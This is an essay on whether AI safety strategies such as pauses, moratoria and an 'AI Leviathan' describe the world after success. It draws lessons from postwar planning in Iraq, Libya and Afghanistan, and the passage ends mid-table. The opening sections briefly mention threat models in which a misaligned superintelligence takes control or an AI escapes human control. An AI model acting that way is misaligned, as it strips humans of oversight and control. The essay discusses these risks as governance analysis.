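# Do AI safety strategies say what the world looks like after they succeed?

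## What a plan for the world after success would have to contain

AI safety strategy is the part of AI safety and AI governance that deals with how humanity might get through the arrival of very capable AI. The proposals include worldwide pauses on training new models, treaties between the United States and China, new international agencies, and races that a safety-minded company should win. They usually explain in some detail what governments or companies ought to stop, cap, build or win. A plan for the world afterwards would have to explain separately who would have authority over AI, under what rules, and why anyone should expect the arrangement to last.

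The fear behind all these strategies is mostly of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a dependable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, might take control and keep it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), consider this the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon. They also fear misuse (to make biological weapons, for instance), war between great powers, and the lock-in of bad conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of the field, but people with other starting points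 share some of its worries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that AI could "rupture the balance of power" between states, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy as well as risking war and loss of control. If AI systems doing AI research led to very fast progress, known as an intelligence explosion, governments would have little time to react to any of this.

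In Barnett and Scher's favoured response, governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development everywhere. They later use it for a short pause, which gives them time to set up a long moratorium. Researchers then work on safety, possibly for decades, until development can resume. This sequence is a theory of change, the steps by which a strategy should bring about its goal. The pause and the moratorium are interim states, temporary arrangements that should give way to something else. An interim state needs an exit condition, which is a stated test for ending it and a decision about who judges whether the test has been met. Barnett and Scher would keep the halt until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. This is a rough test, and it doesn't specify whose confidence counts.

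The end state is the lasting arrangement of authority, rules and enforcement that should exist once a strategy has succeeded. In this example, it is whatever would govern AI after the moratorium lifts. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plainer version of the same agenda, describes a lasting, global, enforceable moratorium covering all dangerous AI activities, which would run "until the field is advanced enough to build powerful systems safely". It does not specify who would build those systems or who would supervise the builders, as a description of the end state would have to. Barnett and Scher acknowledge this gap, listing "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the strategy they favour.

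Leaving the later stages vague is a problem even for people who care only about the pause. Most pauses would work by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If such a limit collapses, it can leave an overhang of unused chips or banned techniques that let capabilities jump. A pause that ends badly may therefore leave the world worse off than a slower start would have.

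### Why success is harder to describe

*What does success look like*, a forum essay on AI safety agendas, suggests a simple reason why they are vague about success. Each agenda is easy to motivate with a story of something going wrong, such as a thief stealing a model, a company deploying a dangerous one, or an AI escaping human control. Nearly everybody agrees that these are bad. A story of things going right involves claims about values and power, so it attracts critics at once. But one working path is enough for success, whereas avoiding failure means avoiding every path to it, and the essay concludes that somebody will eventually have to choose a path to success and follow it.

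Stability makes the asymmetry worse. *What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, MaxRa and colleagues, 2022) sketches six stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well, including a US-Chinese agreement and a state project on the scale of Apollo. A reader commented that a stable failure is easy to imagine, because human extinction would probably be permanent, but that a stable success is harder to model. The reader asked whether one well-aligned system would be enough for the field to consider its work finished. A reply suggested that the most likely good outcome would resemble today's situation with nuclear weapons but be less stable, with some norms, some organisations working against proliferation, and a risk that a small disturbance could destroy the whole system.

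People who work on this full time were not much further along in 2025. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped organise a workshop that July on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can), told the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". An organiser's notes, *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, describe the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is one participant's judgement of a young field, and it may be deliberately provocative. Still, the announcement of a third meeting for May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, opens with the question of what good stable states people might hope to reach.

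### The case for naming an endgame

Katzke and Bullock (2024), in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, argue that AI governance should aim at existential security, a condition in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is very low and stays low. They call such a condition an endgame, and an endgame together with a strategy for reaching it a theory of victory. The phrase comes from military thinking and was already in use in 2022, when Rethink Priorities included it in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people with some knowledge of the field and received 107 responses.

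Part of the argument is that risk accumulates. If the danger in each period never becomes negligible, catastrophe is all but certain eventually, so managing threats one after another forever cannot be the goal. Katzke and Bullock also think it is easier to steer towards one outcome than away from several. They compare this to chess, where a beginner does better to learn one good arrangement of pieces than to memorise every opening trap. Groups that work on separate threats can also undercut each other without noticing, since nobody has said what they are jointly trying to reach. The chess comparison seems the weakest part of the argument, because chess has fixed rules and centuries of recorded games, and a beginner can look up which arrangements work.

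They then require an endgame to be secure, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, and to preserve humanity's options, so that people don't get stuck in a bad or mediocre future. The strategy must be plausible, so it can't rely on persuading every AI company to stop at once voluntarily. It must also prescribe action, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The endgame and strategy together should be robust across different assumptions about when transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves and how hard safety turns out to be, which probably means a set of conditional plans.

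Katzke and Bullock apply the tests to three candidates without choosing between them. An indefinite moratorium on AI beyond some threshold would give security for as long as it held, and humanity could lift it later, but enforcing it would take unprecedented global coordination. A commenter on *AI governance needs a theory of victory* thought even this understated the difficulty. The commenter argued that because algorithms keep improving, a permanent ban would eventually have to cover personal computers and smartphones, while a temporary one could probably get by with controlling data centres for 10 or 20 years. The commenter added that anyone who wants a temporary ban should say so explicitly. This matters because "moratorium" can mean either an interim state or an end state, and the two need very different enforcement.

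The second candidate is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, with the power to enforce existential security on everyone else. It might solve the enforcement problem, but it could also make an early mistake permanent. Katzke and Bullock admit that the plan is "clearly underspecified" and that they cannot say who should build the system, when it should receive its powers, or how to ensure that it served humanity's collective interests. The remaining candidate, defensive acceleration, would steer money and research so that defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones. Katzke and Bullock judge it plausible but difficult, partly because people can't always tell in advance which technologies favour defence, and they suspect that it works better alongside a moratorium than alone.

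Not everyone thinks that strategists should pick a destination now. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality* (this is Charlie Bullock, not Katzke's co-author), recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act. This is appealing when nobody knows how AI will develop. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, compared nine high-level visions and found that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in nearly all of them. But they also found measures whose value depends on the destination. For example, a larger American lead over China looks less valuable to someone who hopes to preserve an international balance of power. So a government can decide on some measures before it chooses an end state, but its decisions on others will favor particular end states even if it hasn't chosen one.

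### Six questions

A theory of victory can pass Katzke and Bullock's tests in outline and still leave out the institutions. Short answers to six questions would supply them.

1. Who holds authority? "Humanity" and "the international community" won't do, since neither can sign an order.
2. How do the parties settle disagreements? Two governments may read the same inspection report differently, and one reading has to prevail.
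3. Who enforces the rules, with what money and staff? MIRI suggests monitoring advanced chips, restricting the publication of some algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work. All of these need a payroll.
4. What keeps the arrangement in place when leaders, interests or technology change? An agreement that suits every signatory on the first day may stop suiting one of them after an election, or after training a dangerous model becomes much cheaper.
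5. When does it end, and who decides? For an interim state this is the exit condition. "Never" is a legitimate answer for an end state, though somebody will still need the power to amend it.
6. What happens if an assumption proves false?

The last question is easy to skip. Regime change, the removal of a state's government by foreign force or with decisive foreign help, shows most clearly why it matters. In Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan, the old government fell but planning for what followed failed, so stabilization (restoring security, basic services and working government after fighting or the fall of a regime) never properly took hold. Military strategists can study past wars, but AI strategists have no earlier superintelligence to study, so they have to learn from failures in other fields.

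The questions also apply to plans that deliberately leave the final outcome open, because someone has to govern in the meantime. One example is viatopia, an intermediate state from which humanity could later choose among good futures.

### Four properties that come apart

An end state can be specified, stable, reachable or desirable, and having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. Bertrand Russell's proposal after Hiroshima, which Katzke and Bullock quote at length, was fairly well specified. An international authority would have the sole power to make atomic bombs, control all uranium, and keep enough armed force to guard both. Russell thought the authority would be irresistible, and it might have been, but it was never created. The United States did gain a nuclear monopoly in 1945, but lost it four years later.

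Light-Touch, in which governments leave most decisions to AI companies, is the easiest of Barnett and Scher's scenarios to reach because it resembles the present, but they have seen no credible account of how it could remain stable. A worldwide dictatorship with AI surveillance might be stable and easy to specify, but hardly anyone would want to live in it. Nobody has yet specified the AI Leviathan, which might be so stable that nobody could undo it.

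A strategy's failure to describe the world after success is weaker evidence against it than critics may assume, because people sometimes arrive at durable institutions that no one planned. But without knowing who would hold authority and who would enforce the rules, an outsider can't estimate whether the arrangement would last ten years or a hundred.

### The arithmetic of stability

Suppose an arrangement has the same chance h of breaking down each year, regardless of what happened before. It gets through one year with probability 1 − h, through two years with (1 − h)², and through T years with (1 − h)^T. The average wait until breakdown is 1/h years.

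| Yearly chance of breakdown (h) | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 100 years |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% | 33 years |

These values of h are illustrations; nobody has measured h for an AI treaty. But a moratorium with a 3% chance of breaking down each year would more likely than not collapse before a thirty-year research programme had finished, even though 3% a year sounds fairly safe.

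The same formula applies to catastrophe itself. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, pointed out that a 1% yearly chance of existential catastrophe comes to about 63% over a century, and concluded that a good plan should keep reducing the yearly risk instead of holding it at a low constant. A commenter objected that a constant rate would be fine if it were low enough, say one failure in many millions of years. That seems right on human timescales, but any constant rate above zero eventually leads to failure, while a falling rate may not. For example, if h starts at 3% and falls smoothly, halving every ten years, the chance of never failing is a little under two in three.

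The formula also shows that Katzke and Bullock's security test is less strict than it sounds. If the failure rate is constant, an expected 300 years to failure implies about a 28% chance of failure in the first century. Even an expected 1,000 years implies a chance of nearly 10%, which few people would call negligible when the risk is extinction.

A constant h is a simplification. h probably rises under a ban that covers only data centres, as better algorithms bring dangerous training within reach of smaller machines. It may fall under an agency that gains experienced staff and a record of fair decisions. Bad years also cluster, since a war or a change of government can strain several safeguards at once. Not every breakdown leads to catastrophe, since the parties may repair a broken agreement if the overhang it leaves behind gives them time.

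## Iraq in 2003: much planning, built on assumptions that failed

American officials wrote many plans for postwar Iraq in the sixteen months before the March 2003 invasion, although people often say they had none. Some of these plans quite accurately predicted the trouble that followed, so the case is relevant even to people who already intend to write a plan. RAND's *After Saddam* (2008), by Nora Bensahel and six colleagues, reconstructs the planning from documents and interviews with the officials who did it. The US Army paid for the research, which may have influenced how the book divides blame between soldiers and civilians, although it criticizes both harshly.

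### Sixteen months of planning

On 27 November 2001, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, to plan how to remove Saddam Hussein. A month later its commander, General Tommy Franks, briefed President George W. Bush on a four-phase campaign. Phase IV covered everything after major combat. It aimed to leave Iraq with a representative government, no weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to defend its borders and keep order at home. Franks expected this to take "years, not months", and his chart listed the duration as "unknown". In August 2002 he said that American troops should leave when Iraqis could govern effectively, whatever the date, and nobody on the National Security Council (NSC) disagreed.

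So the planners had an end state, and even a rough exit condition, almost from the beginning. But they never settled the interim state, meaning who would keep order and run the country between the fall of the old government and the arrival of the new one.

The State Department worked on this problem separately, through the Future of Iraq Project, which Secretary of State Colin Powell approved in February 2002. From July, its seventeen working groups brought Iraqis together to discuss subjects from public finance to war crimes, and they produced more than 2,000 pages in 13 volumes. The papers set no priorities and gave nobody responsibility for any step, so RAND does not consider them a plan for rebuilding Iraq, although press reports later called them one. The organisers wanted to collect expertise and get Iraqis talking to one another. The project raised many of the right questions, and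 somebody could have turned the answers into a plan. But other agencies got no official briefing on it until October 2002, reportedly because of fears that they would dismiss it as an attempt to undermine support for the war.

From August 2002, officials from several agencies met three times a week in an Executive Steering Group and spent most of their time on the war itself. A working group under it wrote detailed plans for humanitarian relief but vague ones for reconstruction. At the Pentagon, the Office of Special Plans drafted policy on an interim government, the Iraqi army and the ruling Baath Party.

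The most thorough list of what an occupation would involve was in *Reconstructing Iraq* (Crane and Terrill, 2003), an Army War College study published a month before the invasion. It set out 135 tasks in 21 categories, with a table showing who should do each one in the first six months, the next six, the second year and after that. Crane and Terrill marked a task "critical" if neglecting it would put the whole mission at risk, and these included securing the borders and getting police on duty. By RAND's count, the military would be solely responsible for 70 tasks in the first six months and share responsibility for another 28, together nearly three quarters of the list. Senior commanders expected to hand over to civilians in that same period.

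Crane and Terrill took their warnings from recent history. When American troops destroyed Panama's defence force in 1989, looting spread, and the one military police battalion had orders to run a detention facility, guard convoys and key buildings, and stand ready to restore order. In Haiti in 1994 the military planned much better, but civilian agencies were slow to arrive and soldiers ended up advising government ministries. Haiti slid back into chaos after the troops left. In Iraq, they expected rebuilding to take years of commitment, but they also expected violent resistance to become more likely the longer the Americans stayed. Their table sets out who should do what in more detail than any of the official plans did, but it was only advice that commanders were free to ignore.

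### An office with eight weeks

Bush apparently decided in October 2002 that the Defense Department should run postwar Iraq, but the formal directive came only on 20 January 2003. Some officials guessed that naming a coordinator earlier would have embarrassed American diplomats at the United Nations. About eight weeks before the war, the department set up the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA) under Jay Garner, a retired lieutenant general. The Pentagon's policy chief told Garner to coordinate the existing plans, not to write new ones.

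Garner estimated that he needed at least 300 people before leaving for the region, but he left with 151. Other agencies were slow to lend staff to a Pentagon office. When Garner recruited Tom Warrick, who had led the Future of Iraq Project, Rumsfeld told him to remove Warrick and said the decision came from too high a level for Rumsfeld to overturn.

On 21 and 22 February, ORHA gathered several hundred officials to review its plans, and someone asked who would provide security after Saddam fell. Central Command's representatives answered that the military would defeat his forces but would not police the country afterwards, and nobody else took on the job. ORHA officials later prepared a briefing to show that soldiers would have to step in if the Iraqi police could not cope. They took it at least as far as the deputies of the cabinet secretaries, but the answer didn't change.

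ORHA's plans also assumed a different invasion from the one the generals intended. Garner meant to begin in the southern city of Basra as soon as troops had secured it. In the second week of March, he learned that most of the troops would go straight to Baghdad and that the military expected ORHA to enter the capital after 120 days.

In January the Joint Staff created a small headquarters, Task Force IV, to plan for Phase IV and later to grow into the postwar command. It had 58 staff positions and a one-star general, who had to bargain with three- and four-star generals. On 21 February it asked for guidance on ten matters, including which legal system would apply in Iraq, which currency would be legal tender and what to do with the prisons. It received no reply. The land commander disbanded it at the end of March, and some of its members took their hard drives with them.

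One warning came from inside the land command, where Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson ran a "red team", a group whose job is to attack its own side's plan. By mid-February some of the planning staff had concluded that the campaign would defeat its own purpose. Peterson later wrote that it was "specifically designed to break all control mechanisms of the regime". That would leave criminals, terrorists and former officials free to act, with American units in the wrong places to stop them. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the land commander, heard this and kept his plan, because the Iraqi army was the greater immediate threat and he did not have enough troops to deal with both. No one on the staff was willing to raise the matter with him again.

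His planners did write a separate plan for the aftermath, Eclipse II. They released the final coordinating draft on 12 April, three days after the statue of Saddam came down in Baghdad. Central Command finished its own reconstruction plan at the end of the month. By then, looters had wrecked much of the infrastructure that the bombing had spared.

### What the planners took for granted

Most of these plans relied on the same few beliefs about Iraq, including that the police would stay at their posts and that army units would surrender intact and then help to keep order. Both forces largely dispersed during the fighting. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps, recalled that when his troops reached Baghdad "everybody had gone home", including the people who ran the water plants and the electricity grid. The land command had calculated how many brigades it would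 need to maintain security if there was an effective local police force, but nobody had calculated how many it would need without one.

Officials also expected the ministries to keep working after their ministers and a few senior Baathists left. ORHA prepared a team of advisers for each of 23 ministries, to work with the most senior remaining civil servant, whom planners called the "last Iraqi standing". But looters destroyed the headquarters of 17 of the 23. They took the furniture, then the wiring and plumbing, and then set fire to the buildings. Garner's staff had to walk around Baghdad asking people whether they knew anyone who worked for a ministry. They also discovered several ministries that American intelligence had not known about, including one for youth.

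Three days before the war, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet the troops as liberators. RAND reports that most Iraqis did see them that way at first. By June 2004, an overwhelming majority saw them as occupiers. The belief had already done harm by then, because officials who thought of the troops as liberators were reluctant to accept an occupier's duties. The 3rd Infantry Division later reported that, because officials refused those duties, its commanders did not initially impose curfews or take control of local government, as an occupying power may.

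A friendly and orderly Iraq would have allowed a quick exit. The administration hoped to cut American forces to two divisions, or 30,000 to 40,000 troops, by the autumn of 2003. In May of that year, the government-funded United States Institute of Peace noted that Pentagon planners were describing a six-month commitment. It advised Washington to prepare for one that might outlast the seven-year occupations of Germany and Japan (USIP, 2003). In late 2004, more than 100,000 American troops were still in Iraq, with no departure in sight.

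The withdrawal also depended on help from other states. A third division, from a coalition country that planners had not yet identified, was to join the two American ones. Task Force IV had drawn a map with seven multinational sectors. But the US Army and Marine Corps ended up doing most of the stabilization and reconstruction work outside Baghdad, partly because the civilian authority had only half of its authorized staff.

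The humanitarian planners, by contrast, prepared for a crisis. They expected the war to displace up to two million more people and to disrupt the food rations on which about 60% of Iraqis depended, so they stockpiled more than three million daily rations and consulted aid organisations about which sites to keep off the target list. The crisis didn't happen, largely because the war was short and left the supply networks working. RAND still considers the planning prudent, which seems right. The planning also shows that the same government could prepare for bad outcomes when it wanted to. Perhaps predicting refugees was easier because, unlike predicting a long and expensive occupation, it didn't sound like an argument against the war.

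RAND judged the failed assumptions "not unreasonable" individually. But a plan that needs several reasonable assumptions to hold at once is riskier than any one of them. If five independent assumptions each have an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The Iraqi assumptions were not independent. The police, the army and the ministries all depended on the regime that the invasion was designed to break, so when it fell, none of them could make up for the loss of the others. If the assumptions had been independent, the planners would have had a lower chance of complete success but a higher chance of partial success.

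### Twenty soldiers for every thousand people

The clearest sign that the plan lacked resources is the number of soldiers Iraq would have needed. Outside powers had kept order with 18.6 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in Bosnia and 20 in Kosovo, so planners used a rule of thumb of about 20. Iraq had about 25 million people, so by that rule it needed about 500,000 soldiers, plus police.

| Estimate or force | Soldiers | Per 1,000 Iraqis |
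|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb from Bosnia and Kosovo | 500,000 | 20 |
| Task Force IV's estimate for the Army's chief of staff | 300,000–500,000 | 12–20 |
| Franks's planned maximum | 250,000 | 10 |
| Actual force at the start of Phase IV | about 165,000 | 6.6 |
| Administration's hope for autumn 2003 | 30,000–40,000 | 1.2–1.6 |

Baghdad was worse off than the country as a whole. The six brigades there could put about 15,000 soldiers on active security duty among 6.2 million people, or 2.4 per 1,000. By the rule, the city alone needed 124,000.

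General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate in February 2003 that the occupation would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told a House committee that this was "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to conceive that keeping the peace could take more troops than winning the war. But it can, because precision weapons let fewer soldiers defeat the enemy's forces and take the capital, while each ministry, hospital and power station still needs its own guards against looters.

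The force was also smaller than the plan required. Franks's plan called for troops to keep arriving after the fighting until the country met the goals of Phase IV. But when American forces entered Baghdad, he and Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements without asking the planning staffs below them.

The rule is only a rough guide, because it comes mostly from two small European territories and the right number also depends on terrain, the level of violence and how neighbouring countries behave. A force of 500,000 might have prevented more looting but also provoked more resentment. Still, the shortfall was so large that the exact ratio hardly matters. Even at half the Balkan ratio, Iraq would have needed 250,000 soldiers, which was Franks's own number.

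### The first two orders

On 24 April, three days after Garner reached Baghdad, Rumsfeld told him that Bush would appoint L. Paul Bremer as his permanent envoy. Bremer arrived on 12 May to set up the Coalition Provisional Authority, which had the full powers of an occupying government. Its first order removed members of the Baath Party from public posts. The second, on 23 May, dissolved the armed forces and the defence ministry.

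Both reversed policies that Bush had endorsed in March. The NSC staff had recommended removing 25,000 full members of the party, a little over 1% of the two million people on the government payroll. Membership alone would not disqualify anyone, though members would have to show why they should keep their jobs, and there would be no second round of removals. The staff had also advised dismantling the Republican Guard and the paramilitary forces but keeping regular army units in barracks, putting them to work on reconstruction and forming three to five divisions as the core of a new force. They wanted to keep the regular units because demobilising hundreds of thousands of soldiers at once would put them out on the street. Task Force IV and the Office of Special Plans had also wanted to keep the army.

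The officials RAND interviewed all agreed that Washington had made both decisions before Bremer left for Iraq, but the researchers could not establish who took part in making them. Garner said that Bremer had come with "a suitcase full of directives". So the agreed policy on two of the most important questions of the occupation lasted about two months.

The second order had some justification, because the army had already dispersed and the policy of keeping its units in barracks had failed before Bremer cancelled it. But the order also ruled out recalling those units, so the Authority had to build an army and a police force almost from scratch as security worsened. When it tried to use early units of the new army inside Iraq, some soldiers refused to fight and others deserted. The ministries turned out to have little capacity once the Baathists had gone. An insurgency had started to develop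 almost as soon as major combat ended, so it is hard to say how much of the later violence the two orders caused.

### Several plans and no owner

The US government therefore did have plans, contrary to the popular claim, but no one was responsible for the plans as a whole. The Pentagon was formally in charge from January, but the State Department, the aid agency USAID and the military commands had each made their own plans, and the NSC left basic questions open, such as whether soldiers or civilians would govern Iraq. The NSC issued its guidance in late March, after the war had started. Nobody had prepared an alternative in case the police disappeared. Central Command's reconstruction plan provided no extra troops or equipment, so the units that had just fought the war would have had to carry it out.

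Having no plan and having a plan with unexamined assumptions can both end in looted ministries, but they need different remedies. Officials with no plan should write one, while officials with a plan like this one should ask how they would notice each assumption failing, who would then act, and with what resources. For the assumption that the Iraqi police would keep order, that would have meant making a commander responsible for the streets of Baghdad and keeping some battalions in reserve for him, rather than writing more about reconstruction.

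RAND mainly blames a single optimistic view of the aftermath, which senior officials held and nobody seriously challenged. In its view, the most serious result was that no one was given the responsibility or the means to provide security. In 2005, a British House of Commons committee similarly found that American and British planning had not fully reflected the wide range of predictions made before the war.

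*Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), covers six years of rebuilding and puts more weight on what happened after the invasion than before it. *Spending on Iraqi reconstruction "wasted"* (Wilkins, 2009) reports that the history blames poor security, "dramatic course changes" in strategy and weak contract management, and considers fraud a relatively small problem. A leaked draft was harsher about the period before the war. According to a New York Times passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Draft Report*, the draft blamed the first damage on Pentagon officials who were "hostile to the idea" of rebuilding another country and had hampered the work before the invasion.

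Optimism about rebuilding can be corrected more easily than hostility to it. An optimist may change course when a red team shows that the police could vanish, but someone who doesn't want the job has a reason to ignore the red team and may find a rosy forecast convenient. The evidence fits both explanations. Wolfowitz later conceded that defence officials had underestimated the problem, which suggests an honest mistake. But Central Command had refused responsibility for policing even when ORHA asked directly what would happen if the Iraqis couldn't do it, which suggests it didn't want the job.

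Some Pentagon officials told RAND that the real error was the occupation itself, and that a government of exiles installed by the autumn of 2003 would have met much less opposition. The State Department and the CIA had argued before the war that such a government would have no legitimacy at home. The closest test was the Governing Council that Bremer appointed in July 2003, which exiles and Kurds dominated and which was never popular with Iraqis. But the council served under an occupation, so its unpopularity does not quite settle the argument.

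Bremer said in 2004 that more troops, from the beginning and throughout, would have improved matters more than any other single change. RAND's researchers accept that nobody can prove what better planning would have achieved. But they think it would very likely have made Iraq more manageable, because the force sent was large enough for Iraqis to resent but too small to keep them safe.

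## Libya in 2011 and Afghanistan after 2001: a missing end state and a detailed one

The governments that bombed Libya in 2011 had watched the occupation of Iraq go wrong and were determined not to occupy Libya. They helped remove Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled for almost 42 years, without settling who would keep order after him. Within three years, the country had two rival governments. In Afghanistan ten years earlier, by contrast, Afghan leaders and outside powers had agreed on a written plan, with deadlines, for a constitution and an elected government. The resulting republic lasted almost twenty years before it fell to the Taliban, the Islamist movement it had replaced.

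### How protecting civilians turned into removing Gaddafi

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011, and by mid-March his forces were close to Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". Britain, France and the United States began air and missile strikes two days later, and NATO soon took over the campaign. Crispin Blunt, who chaired the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, later said that the memory of Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb troops killed some 8,000 Muslim men and boys in 1995, had influenced ministers' decision (Euronews, 2016).

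Benghazi was out of immediate danger within about a day, but the campaign lasted seven months. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy published a joint article saying that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. But they also wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power, and that NATO should keep going as long as he stayed. So his departure had become a condition for ending the campaign, which the Security Council had never required.

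Lord Richards, the former head of Britain's armed forces, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that he had tried to build checkpoints into the campaign, at which "politics could reassert itself". Such precautions take little effort, and they make somebody ask whether the original job is done and who authorised the next one. They might not have achieved much in Libya. The African Union proposed a ceasefire in April, and Gaddafi accepted it, but the rebels refused any deal that left him in place. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi on 20 October, and NATO ended its operation eleven days later.

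The committee's report, *Libya* (2016), concluded that a limited intervention had drifted by the summer into "an opportunist policy of regime change", without a strategy to support and shape the country afterwards. It also found that the government had overestimated the threat to civilians and missed the Islamists among the rebels, and it held Cameron ultimately responsible. In *Oral evidence* (2016) to the committee, Liam Fox, the defence secretary in 2011, suggested four questions to ask before any intervention: what a good outcome looks like, whether anyone can engineer it, whether Britain has to take part, and how much of the aftermath Britain is willing to take responsibility for. In March 2011 the allies had agreed to take responsibility for "very little" of the aftermath.

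### What the UN and the Libyans had prepared

Several groups prepared for Gaddafi's fall. In April 2011 the UN Secretary-General appointed Ian Martin to coordinate planning for the aftermath. A draft plan that leaked in August included up to 200 unarmed military observers and a similar number of police. But the National Transitional Council, the rebels' political leadership, wanted no foreign military deployment of any kind. In September the UN sent a small civilian mission instead.

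The council had made its own plans, which showed that it had learned from Iraq. In Tripoli, it intended to keep most of Gaddafi's ordinary police at work and bring thousands of them directly under the new authorities. Its constitutional declaration of 3 August set a timetable: a transitional government within 30 days of liberation, an elected congress within 240 days, and then a body to draft a constitution and a referendum to approve it. Libyans elected the congress on 7 July 2012, less than three weeks late, in a mostly peaceful vote.

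Libya therefore had a partial plan. It had rules and a date for choosing a government, and for a year it more or less kept to them. But an end state also needs enforcement, and none of the plans gave anybody the means to disarm the brigades that had won the war. The foreign governments had ruled out sending troops, the council had ruled out receiving them, and it had no proper army of its own. All three facts were public before Tripoli fell.

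Tripoli fell faster than the planners had expected. Brigades from Misrata, Zintan and other towns moved in, took over the airport and public buildings, and stayed. The new authorities could not fight the brigades, so they paid them. The pay attracted recruits, and the number of registered fighters rose to several times the number who had fought Gaddafi. In May 2013 armed men surrounded ministries until the congress passed a law banning Gaddafi-era officials from public office. The purge was much like the one in Iraq, except that militias imposed it. In October gunmen briefly kidnapped the prime minister from his hotel.

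Voters chose a new parliament in June 2014. An alliance of militias then seized the capital and revived the old congress, while the new parliament met in Tobruk, about 1,000 kilometres to the east. Both bodies claimed to be the legitimate authority. The Islamic State used the chaos to take the coastal city of Sirte. Weapons from Gaddafi's stores had already spread across the region. At the end of 2015 the UN brokered an agreement on a unity government, but it became a third claimant instead of replacing the other two. A national election planned for December 2021 never took place.

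Britain's spending reflected the priority it gave to the military campaign. House of Commons Library papers put the cost of the campaign at £320 million and British support for stabilisation projects over nearly four years afterwards at £25 million, according to Middle East Eye's *UK spent 13 times more money bombing Libya than rebuilding it*. The committee drew the same contrast. Including about £15 million in humanitarian aid lowers the ratio from nearly 13 to 8. But Libya was an oil exporter with tens of billions of dollars in foreign assets, so it could have paid for much of its own reconstruction. It lacked a government that could spend the money without handing it to armed groups, and another £300 million from Britain would probably not have created one.

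### The defence of the intervention

The British government rejected the main charge in November 2016. According to the Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*, the government replied that Gaddafi had the "means and motivation" to carry out his threats and that the intervention "undoubtedly" saved civilian lives. It denied having adopted a policy of regime change. Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention* quotes its claim that the objective of protecting civilians and promoting stability "remained clear at all times". Blunt accepted that the wish to protect civilians had been sincere at the start, but not that ministers had understood the implications, which included the collapse of the state.

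Nobody can check how many people would have died in Benghazi without the intervention. Its defenders often point to Syria, where outside powers did not bomb the government in 2011 and the war killed hundreds of thousands. This is a reasonable argument for having intervened, but it doesn't help much in deciding what should have come next. The government accepted many of the committee's recommendations on Libya after Gaddafi but disputed the ones about the basis for intervening, according to WiredGov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016). Obama made a similar distinction in April 2016, when he said that his worst mistake as president was probably failing to plan for the aftermath in Libya, although he still thought it had been right to intervene.

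William Hague, the foreign secretary in 2011, gave a better answer to the charge of neglect when he told the committee that there had been a lot of planning but that Libya's new leaders and institutions had been unable to carry it out. The UN's work and the council's timetable support his claim about the planning. But the plans depended on a council that could not give orders to the militias. Hague could fairly say that Libyans had refused foreign troops and that imposing them would have been worse. In that case the planners needed another way to control the militias. Without one, before they made Gaddafi's removal the goal, they needed an honest estimate of how likely the country was to break up.

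### What the Bonn Agreement specified

The plan for Afghanistan was much more detailed. The United States attacked in October 2001 because the Taliban government was sheltering al-Qaeda. By December the US had ousted the Taliban and, in the words of Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2026), "brokered an agreement with various Afghan militias" on an interim government. The UN convened the talks near Bonn, Germany, with four Afghan groups: the Northern Alliance, whose troops held Kabul; supporters of the exiled king; and two smaller groups of exiles. They signed on 5 December, eight days after the talks began.

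The agreement created an Interim Authority under Hamid Karzai and restored most of the 1964 constitution, without the king, until Afghans could write a new one. It provided for a supreme court, a central bank and a human rights commission. It also set out a sequence of steps, beginning with a *loya jirga*, a traditional grand assembly.

| Step | Deadline set at Bonn | What happened |
|---|---|---|
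| Interim Authority takes power | 22 December 2001 | On the day |
| Emergency loya jirga chooses a transitional government | Within six months | June 2002 |
| Constitutional loya jirga | Within 18 months of the transitional government's start | Met in December 2003, adopted a constitution in January 2004 |
| Elections | By June 2004 | President in October 2004, parliament in September 2005 |

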